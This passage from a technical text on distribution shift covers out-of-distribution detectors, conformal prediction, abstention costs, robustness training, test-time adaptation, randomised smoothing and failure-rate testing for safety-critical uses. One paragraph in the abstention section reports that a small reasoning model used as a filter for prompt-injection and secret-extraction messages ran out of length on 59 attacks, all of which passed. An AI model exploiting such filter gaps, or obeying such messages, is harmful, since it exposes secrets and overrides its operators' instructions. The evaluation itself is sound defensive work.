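$$d_c(x) = \big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the usual variation within classes. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 1 adds 4 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 2. The detector flags the input if even the nearest class is far away. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the most similar training examples.

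Distances don't always work better than probabilities. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists results for a ResNet-50 in which the original Mahalanobis method wrongly accepted 43% of pictures of unfamiliar textures, while the highest-probability baseline accepted 61%. On nature photographs from iNaturalist, the Mahalanobis method did worse, accepting 74% compared with 43% for the baseline.

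### Near and far shifts

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates far shifts, such as textures shown to an object classifier, from near shifts, in which the new classes resemble known ones. Researchers usually report two measures, the AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR@95). The AUROC is the AUC from the hospital studies, here the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. "Positive" here means "familiar", so the 95% refers to familiar inputs accepted, not unfamiliar inputs detected.

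Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 11 ImageNet classifiers. Mahalanobis++ is a version of the Mahalanobis detector that first scales all feature vectors to the same length. Lee and Kang's own score, VarRatio, also takes into account how much the distances to different classes vary.

| Detector | Near, AUROC | Near, FPR@95 | Far, AUROC | Far, FPR@95 |
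|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.772 | 73.2% | 0.852 | 53.6% |
| Energy | 0.718 | 73.4% | 0.785 | 56.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.761 | 76.9% | 0.897 | 44.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 | 64.0% | 0.923 | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 60.4% | 0.938 | 29.5% |

Even the best of these detectors accepted most inputs from the near shifts. Performance also varied widely around the averages. Depending on the classifier, the energy score's AUROC ranged from 0.525, little better than guessing, to 0.904.

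Stronger models make far shifts much easier to detect. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis score to features from DINOv3, a vision model, on nine pairs of datasets. The lowest AUROC across the pairs was 0.864 with a small version of the model and 0.970 with a large one. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which uses a language model that can process images, reports an average FPR@95 of 4.3% on far shifts.

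Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes, called near shifts, remain difficult to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 ImageNet pictures that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish originally labelled as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a model that is 91.5% accurate on correctly relabelled ImageNet pictures. The best detector for each dataset accepted as familiar 1.2% of unfamiliar plants, 16.9% of NINCO, a standard near-shift set, and 65.0% of the new pictures. The new pictures had already misled people, so they are probably harder than most unfamiliar inputs. But choosing the best detector for each dataset makes all three results better than a user could expect, because a user doesn't know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

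Models that compare pictures with written names can also use a list of names for things outside the known classes. When a language model suggested these names, one such model, SigLIP2-g, accepted 51.3% of the new pictures as belonging to known classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the names of the objects actually shown, it accepted only 6.0%. It could therefore distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, but only if someone had listed them in advance.

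The best model for one setting can be the worst for another. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), CLIP accepted 10% of unfamiliar characters as familiar in a test based on handwritten digits, while SigLIP2 accepted 80% and PE-Core 61%. When the familiar data were pictures of pets, CLIP did worst of the three on one near-shift set, accepting 15%, compared with 9% for SigLIP2 and 2% for PE-Core.

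A detector can also take a shortcut by learning what particular datasets look like, rather than how to recognise unfamiliar images in general. Lee and Kang trained detectors on samples of unfamiliar images, then tested them on other images from the same dataset. A detector that used all the features had an FPR@95 of 5.0%, but this rose to 35.3% when it was trained on other unfamiliar datasets instead. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it rose from 26.2% to 79.8%. The detectors had mostly learned the shortcut. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not inflate the results in this way.

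### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs include 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A detector that catches 95% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs gives 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones. The share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{950}{950 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.9\%$$

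Prevalence has the same effect in medical testing. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A low FPR@95 doesn't solve this problem, because the threshold it uses always flags 5% of familiar inputs. At that threshold, Mahalanobis++ detects an average of 36% of unfamiliar inputs in near-shift tests, so only 0.7% of its alarms would be correct.

A change in a whole population of inputs is easier to detect than a single unfamiliar input. If a detector normally flags 50 of every 1,000 scans and suddenly flags 300, something has almost certainly changed, even if most individual alarms are uninformative.

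### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The developer takes labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is at most a threshold. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score from those examples.

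If the new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. In general, if $q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the model is, although a poor model needs larger sets. But it applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose 99% of photographs are taken by day and 1% at night, and the sets contain the correct answer for 90.4% of day photographs and 50% of night ones. Overall coverage is 90%. If half the photographs are later taken at night, coverage falls to about 70%.

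Under covariate shift, importance weights can restore the guarantee. The threshold becomes the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i} w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

In the earlier example of 990 day and 10 night photographs, the weights add up to 1,000, and a new night photograph adds 50, making 1,050. For 90% coverage, the photographs at or below the threshold must have a total weight of at least 945, so at most one of the ten night photographs can lie above it. For 96% coverage, they would need a weight of 1,008, more than their total of 1,000, so the set has to include every possible answer.

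The guarantee also requires correct weights. Even correct weights don't help with concept shift, because the old examples no longer show which answers are right. If an input belongs to an unknown class, no set of known answers can contain the correct one, and the model may still return a set containing only one answer, which is wrong.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily cause an error. A new date stamp may make every picture from a camera look unusual without changing any diagnosis. Tamang and colleagues argue that a classifier of cats and dogs should recognise a dog in a raincoat but reject a fox, even if the fox looks more like the training pictures. A detector that flags whatever looks unusual would reject the dog and accept the fox.

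Familiar inputs can also lead to errors. The nurse's entry of 154 kilograms is an ordinary weight for some patients, so its distance from the training data does little to reveal the mistake. Ambiguous questions can also cause errors. When Delaunay asked whether patients needed "immediate care", Tev1-4B answered yes for every patient whose case was urgent but didn't require resuscitation, where the expected answer was no. When the distinction was explained in the question, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 88.7% and calibration error fell from 26.9 to 7.0 points on the same patient notes.

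### The cost of abstaining

If an error is N times as bad as a review, a model with well-calibrated confidence should abstain when its probability of error exceeds 1/N. For example, if an error is 20 times as bad, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 95%.

In the shortcut example, this rule lets the model answer only when the two features agree. In training conditions, the model answers 77% of cases, and 1.3% of those answers are wrong. After the shift, it answers 50% of cases, and 20% of those answers are wrong. This is better than the 50% error rate without abstention, but much worse than the rule's intended 5% limit. The operator would at least see abstentions rise from 23% to 50%, a sign that something had changed.

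Reviews also take time. If a hospital processes 20,000 scans a day and a detector flags 5% of them, staff have to check 1,000. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day. Abstaining can delay treatment, as it did for patients in Thailand whose retinal photographs were rejected by a system. Driving software can't simply decline to act, because stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash.

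The action a system takes when a model gives no answer matters as much as the threshold. Delaunay tested Qwen3.5-4B, a model that can generate its reasoning before answering, as a filter for messages written to make another model reveal secrets or ignore its instructions. Qwen3.5-4B reached its length limit without answering on 59 of 150 attacks and 4 of 150 harmless messages. The system treated a missing answer as "harmless", so it let all 59 attacks through. Blocking unanswered messages would have stopped those attacks but also rejected the four harmless messages.

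## Trials of methods to reduce the degradation

Flagging a doubtful input leaves someone else to deal with it, so researchers have also tried to make models produce fewer errors on shifted and damaged inputs. For closed loops, where a model's outputs affect its later inputs, DAgger does this by collecting expert labels for the situations the model reaches. Most other methods avoid new labels by changing the training images, the training objective, the deployed model or the damaged input.

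### Training on altered images

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples, with the labels unchanged. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) proposed *AugMix*, a way to make copies that vary widely but still resemble the original. AugMix applies one to three random operations to a picture, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels. It does this three times, blends the three results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original.

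AugMix makes two such copies of each picture. During training, it penalises the network if its class probabilities for the original and the copies, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, differ from their average $M$:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_c p_i(c)\,\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{M(c)}$$

With two classes, if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and one copy but 0.3 for the other copy, the penalty is 0.19. If all three probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero even when the answer is wrong, so training also keeps the ordinary loss.

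AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and its mean flip rate from 57.2 to 37.4, and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, random operations alone reduced another network's error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding blending and the consistency penalty reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the random operations, which varied the training images.

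*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later reported a smaller benefit from AugMix, with an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 72.8 for one trained with AugMix. Its ordinary network had a better score than the earlier study's, and its AugMix network was less accurate on clean images, so differences in training probably explain part of the gap between the studies.

An even simpler method is to add noise to the training images. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues further trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch. With a well-chosen noise level, this matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues had found only a small gain from noise, but they trained a different network from scratch and added noise of varying strength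 to every image.

Rusak and colleagues then trained a second network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier, while the classifier learned to resist it. They reused some noise from earlier rounds so that the classifier would stay resistant to it. Although Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, they report similar results on the corruptions other than noise.

### Similarity to the test corruptions

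Training a model on one kind of noise or blur can make it more robust to other kinds, and so can training on changes that only resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that training on shifted and rotated copies of images helps with motion blur, although none of these operations is a blur. Several slightly shifted copies laid over one another look much like a blurred picture.

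They measured this similarity with a trained network. For each alteration $a$, they computed the average change $f(a)$ that it causes in the network's features, and did the same for each corruption $c$. The distance between a training method and a corruption is the distance to the closest of many sampled alterations:

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

Researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the error rate and the corruption's distance from the training data was above 0.6, so networks generally did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training.

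The distance uses the closest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had it. A developer who knows which kinds of damage to expect can therefore cover many of them in one training set.

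To test how well the methods handle unfamiliar corruptions, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new ones and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They kept the new set about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian noise in random square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
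| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues' generated noise | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

DeepAugment distorts a picture by altering a network's internal representation of it. The first three training methods after ordinary training performed almost equally on ImageNet-C. On the new set, noise patches lost nearly all their benefit, while AugMix kept more than half. But AugMix lowered the error on one kind of noise from 68.6% to 43.2% and barely changed the error on "inverse sparkles", which remained above 76%.

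Yang and colleagues' method shows a similar pattern. It keeps the half of a network's filters whose outputs change least when images are corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the ones it kept. Adding the method to AugMix improved mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but worsened mCE on the dissimilar corruptions from 74.8 to 75.4.

Improving the whole training procedure carried over better to dissimilar corruptions. A modern recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 66.5 on ImageNet-C and from 79.4 to 66.1 on the dissimilar set. ConvNeXt-base, a newer network trained with a modern recipe, scored about 53 on both. These networks are also more accurate on clean images, which accounts for some of the improvement.

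### Training for the worst group

Augmentation works best for changes that a developer can imitate in software. If the training data already contain different hospitals or backgrounds, another option is to train for the group on which the model does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest average loss of any group $g$ instead of the overall average:

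$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(y, f(x))\big]$$

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this on three datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, which asks how two sentences are related, words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction.

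Group DRO at first improved results on CelebA and MultiNLI only slightly. As with importance weights, the effect fades when a network fits every training example, because no group then has a high training loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or put a strong penalty on large parameters to keep the networks from fitting every example.

The table compares accuracy on the worst group. For each method, it shows the best result among the training set-ups they tried.

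| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The gains look even larger when both methods use the same strong penalty. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the rare group is then 21.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO. This exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because the penalty makes ordinary training much worse for the rare group. Group DRO also lowered average accuracy, by about 4 percentage points on Waterbirds when each method used its best set-up.

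The method requires a group label for every training example, so someone must already suspect the shortcut. It also prepares a model only for new mixtures of the listed groups. A model trained to improve its worst result across five hospitals could still fail at a sixth with a different scanner.

### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find features that predict the answer in the same way in every environment, in the hope that they will also work in new ones. For a model with scores $\Phi(x)$, a practical version minimises

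$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $w$ multiplies the model's scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if no small rescaling of the scores would lower the loss in any environment. Suppose a shortcut matches the label 95% of the time at one hospital and 75% at another. No single level of confidence is right for both hospitals, so the penalty is above zero for a model that relies on the shortcut. The penalty is zero for a model that relies on a sound feature that is right 80% of the time at both hospitals.

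Some training methods designed for distribution shift barely improve on ordinary training on the ColoredMNIST test, in which a model sorts handwritten digits into two classes. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The labels contain deliberate errors, so a model that uses only the shape of the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists test accuracies of 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.2% for group DRO and 21.5% for invariant risk minimisation. All three are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had mostly learned colour. The paper's own method reached 59.9%.

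The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. If a developer picks the setting with the best accuracy in the two training environments, the model will rely on colour, because colour predicts the label better there than shape does. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a method for new environments is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. They tested nine methods under the same conditions on DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets they built, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them.

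One explanation, from *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), is that the penalty added by domain generalization methods can raise error on the training data, which then also harms accuracy in new environments. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that the methods differ mainly in how they trade training error against model complexity. They recommend ordinary training with a penalty on complexity, and choosing the strength of that penalty by leaving out one environment at a time. With five hospitals, this means training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating this for each hospital.

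*An Analysis of Model Robustness Across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test conditions, using more than 100,000 trained models. Many of the pairs combined several shifts, such as a new setting and a shortcut learned in training that no longer works. Simple data augmentation did best overall, and a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others.

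Jeon and colleagues' result is compatible with DomainBed's, since ordinary image training usually includes some augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping. It is harder to reconcile with Mintun and colleagues' finding that gains often fail to carry over. But Jeon and colleagues averaged across many shifts, which can hide cases like the inverse sparkles, where augmentation did almost nothing. For a new project, well-tuned ordinary training with varied augmentation is therefore a sensible baseline, and group DRO is worth trying when the developer can name the groups at risk.

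### Keeping a pretrained model's robustness

Many developers now start from a model such as CLIP, whose varied training data make it fairly robust, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning improves accuracy on similar data but can undo some of the robustness. WiSE-FT, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning:

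$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The developer then uses the single averaged model, so it costs no more to run than the original.

Suppose a model adds up two features, with weights of 1.0 for a sound one and 0.2 for a shortcut. Fine-tuning changes the weights to 1.2 and 1.6, so the shortcut determines the output whenever the two conflict. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives 1.1 and 0.9, so the sound feature determines the output again. If the features are as reliable as in the earlier shortcut example, averaging raises accuracy from 50% to 80% after the shift but lowers it from 95% to 80% in training conditions.

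The trade-off was much milder for CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues reported gains over earlier methods of 4 to 6 percentage points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. But averaging the parameters can only preserve robustness that the original model had. If CLIP never learned to interpret a particular kind of scan, its original parameters won't help with a shift in those scans. The two sets of parameters must also be closely related, because averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces one that doesn't work.

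### Adapting the model during use

A deployed model receives a stream of unlabelled inputs that reveal something about the new conditions. The simplest way to use them is to update the network's normalisation statistics. Many image networks rescale each internal value $z$ using a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ from the training data:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{s}$$

Suppose a value inside a network has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, but a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in fog. A reading of 7 is high for fog, but normalizing it with the clear-weather statistics gives −0.75, which later layers treat as low. Normalizing it with statistics from the foggy images gives +1. Steffen Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that switching to statistics from the corrupted images, with no other change, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, a larger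 improvement than AugMix achieved in either comparison.

The update relies on each batch containing a normal mixture of cases. If a clinic sends a batch of scans only from ill patients, signs of illness become part of the new average, and subtracting that average can hide them.

Tent, a method from 2021, also adjusts the scale and offset that follow each normalisation step. It does so to minimise the entropy of the model's predictions:

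$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Tent lowers the entropy of a model's predictions, which makes the model more confident. Entropy is 0.67 for probabilities of 60% and 40%, and 0.33 for 90% and 10%. Greater confidence helps when most of the model's answers are right, but the formula doesn't use correct labels. A model that gave every image the same answer with complete confidence would have zero entropy, the best possible score.

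Errors can build up as a model adapts to its own mistakes. In 2023 Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on long streams of images with slowly changing corruptions. All but one eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting the model to its original state at intervals did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods.

Several methods aim to prevent this collapse. According to *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), EATA adapts only to inputs it classifies as reliable and protects important parameters, while CoTTA averages predictions and randomly restores some original parameters. The paper's own method, also called GramLoop, changes no parameters. It runs the image through a few of the network's layers again and accepts the resulting changes mainly where they preserve the relations between parts of the image.

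GramLoop avoids this kind of drift because it doesn't change the model's parameters, but its gains were tiny. On naturally shifted photographs, the detection score rose from 66.26 to 66.52. On four sets of artificially damaged images, the gains were between 0.04 and 0.09 points. The 95% intervals for those four exclude zero, so the improvement is probably real, but it is too small to matter to most users.

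*Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (Modi, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP to one image at a time. The method runs CLIP on the image once, then trains a small new network to reproduce CLIP's internal features at randomly chosen positions and layers. The small network supplies the features for the final answer, and the system discards it before the next image, which prevents errors from building up. The paper reports a 9.8% gain in accuracy over unadapted CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet. However, training a network for every image may take too long for a car that has to react within a fraction of a second.

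Another approach corrects the model's internal features for a specific kind of damage. *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about medical images. When CT scans used fewer X-ray views, accuracy on questions with fixed answers fell from 79.6% to 78.2% for GPT-5-Mini and from 75.7% to 64.3% for InternVL-3-9B, an open model. The paper's method compares an image's features with stored examples of six kinds of image noise, then shifts the features by the typical difference between clean and noisy images. It needs examples of each kind in advance, so it may fail to correct other faults or correct them wrongly.

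### Repairing damaged text

Repairing text before a language model answers seems easier, because spellcheckers already exist. Zhu and colleagues, whose experiments measured the harm from typing errors, tested a spellchecker, an instruction meant to help the model cope with errors, and a request that the model correct the text itself, all on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first row shows the loss from the errors, and the other rows show changes from that reduced level.

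| | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | −10 | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Spellchecker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Instruction | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

Each figure is based on only 100 questions, so the spellchecker's effects could all be due to chance. It didn't restore the lost accuracy, but the trial doesn't show that it did any harm. Self-repair failed much more clearly on BoolQ, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that contained the answer. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, completely repaired BoolQ questions with wrong-key typos but made no difference in the other three tests.

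Zhu and colleagues also built a tool that looks for words the tokeniser has split into unusual fragments and replaces them with similar words from a vocabulary. It was fairly good at finding damaged words but restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and 22% to 25% of its repairs were false. It never significantly improved accuracy in tests across four models and two tasks.

When the researchers restored the exact original tokens, accuracy returned fully to normal. This had to happen, since the models then received the undamaged question, but it shows how much depends on recovering the right word. A wrong repair can be worse than none, because a spellchecker that changes a misspelled drug name into the name of another drug removes the only visible sign of a mistake. For numbers and drug names, asking the person who typed the text is safer than guessing.

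### Reading text as pixels

Some language models avoid tokens by drawing the text as an image and dividing it into small patches. A typing error then changes a few pixels without splitting a word into unfamiliar pieces. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that use tokens. The models judged whether film reviews were positive (SST-2) and how two sentences were related (MNLI).

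| Accuracy, clean → 40% typing errors | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| PIXEL | 85.5% → 82.6% | 62.2% → 57.8% |
| BERT | 92.3% → 73.5% | 76.2% → 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% → 86.1% | 83.2% → 67.2% |

PIXEL lost much less accuracy than BERT, but its initial accuracy was so much lower that it overtook BERT only on SST-2 at the highest error rate. RoBERTa did better than PIXEL at every error rate on both tasks. It is still the best choice of the three, although it lost more accuracy on SST-2 than PIXEL did.

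PIXEL was also harder to fine-tune. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the parameters. BERT learned MNLI in all 60 runs across six learning rates. At one of these rates, nine of ten PIXEL runs succeeded, but none did at a rate 25% higher. The comparison covers small models on two tasks, and better pixel models could narrow the gap in clean accuracy.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

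None of the methods above guarantees that a particular input change will leave the answer unchanged. Randomised smoothing does, for changes up to a certain size. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for any change shorter than

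$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer under noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. For $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.32.

This is also the distance to a flat boundary at which 10% of noisy copies would fail. The proof shows that, of all classifiers that give the same answer for 90% of noisy copies, one with a flat boundary loses that majority fastest as the input moves towards the boundary. After the input moves a distance $r$, the share of noisy copies that still get that answer is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $r = 0.32$.

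A developer has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, which also limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. Using 100,000 copies takes 100 times the computation but raises the radius only to 0.95. More noise also increases the radius for given probabilities, but it hides details and so tends to lower accuracy.

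A radius of 0.32 covers almost no ordinary image corruption. In a picture with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by one step on the 256-level scale is a change of length 1.52, and turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1.73. Even rounding the values to 256 levels typically changes the picture by about 0.44. Fog, snow, blur, lower contrast and a one-pixel sideways shift usually change it far more, so the guarantee covers none of them at realistic strengths, though the model may still handle them.

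Researchers have extended the idea by randomising a rotation angle or a brightness setting instead of the pixels. The guarantee then covers a range of angles or brightness levels, but each kind of change needs its own analysis, and no single setting describes every foggy scene. The original guarantee is more useful for inputs with few values. If a controller uses ten sensor readings on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 allows an error of 0.1 in all ten readings at once, or slightly over 0.3 in one of them.

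## How much testing a safety-critical use requires

No method removes all errors, so before an organisation uses a model where mistakes can injure people, it has to decide what failure rate it can accept and how much testing would show that the model meets that rate. Average accuracy isn't enough for either decision, because it doesn't reflect how often people will use the model or whether an error is harmless or fatal.

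### Failure rate, number of uses and severity

The expected harm from a system depends on all three:

$$H = N\sum_k p_k\,s_k$$

Here $N$ is the number of uses, $p_k$ is the probability that one use leads to a failure of type $k$, and $s_k$ is the harm such a failure causes.

Suppose two programs each check a million prescriptions a year. Program A makes a mistake on 0.1% of them, and 1 in 100 of its mistakes could kill the patient. Program B makes a mistake on 0.2%, but only 1 in 1,000 of its mistakes could kill the patient. Program A is more accurate, but it makes 10 potentially fatal mistakes a year and program B makes 2.

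The number of uses matters just as much. In a clinic that writes 1,000 prescriptions a year, program A would make a potentially fatal error about once a century. The clinic's staff could use it for their whole careers and honestly report that it had never endangered anyone. At a million prescriptions a year, it would make such an error almost every month.

In a closed loop, one error can make the next more likely, so $p_k$ has to be the failure rate for a whole drive or course of treatment, not for a single prediction.

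### Requiring every answer to be right

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested how consistently 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answer easy questions. They wrote 136 families of questions, each with an original "seed" question, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants with different names, wording or layout. Every model answered each question six times.

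If $c$ of the six answers to a question are right, the model's single-try accuracy is $c/6$. The stricter measure is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right:

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

If four of a question's six answers are sampled at random without replacement, the probability that all four are right is 1 when all six answers are right, 1/3 when five are, 1/15 when four are and zero when three or fewer are. Multiplying these probabilities for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 sampled answers are right.

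Suppose a model answers the four questions in a family correctly 6, 6, 6 and 5 times out of 6. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%, but the one wrong answer lowers its strict score for the family from 100% to $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The table's last column shows what the strict score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

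| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

The models scored higher than the figures in the last column because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. A model that always failed the same 12 of the 544 questions and never failed another would have a single-try score of 97.8%. If those 12 questions were in 12 different families, its strict score would be 91%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's errors probably follow this pattern closely.

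The remedy for errors depends on whether they repeat. If a model errs at random on 10% of its answers to a question, taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to 2.8%, but this doesn't help if the model always gets the question wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over the 18 models, about half of the lost strict score came from questions that a model failed all six times.

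Asking another company's model may not help either. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant received 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 out of 324 for the other three combined.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. This is a concern for any use that depends on a camera, although most of the exam's pictures came from an image generator, not a real sensor.

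These scores don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel had failed it. The exam therefore contains far more difficult cases than an ordinary sample would. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their failures didn't influence the selection, but these models may share weaknesses with panel models from the same company.

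Individual human raters, working without calculators, also made mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the retained seed questions correctly, even though the researchers had already removed every seed that fewer than three of four raters solved. All five models in the table scored higher on a single try. The raters answered each seed only once and never saw the variants, so they have no strict score, and we can't tell whether a person would be more consistent than a model.

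The choice of 16 answers is also arbitrary. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day needs a much longer run of successes. Six answers per question are too few to reveal small failure rates, because a model that fails a question 5% of the time still has a 74% chance of getting it right six times in a row.

### What a test without failures can show

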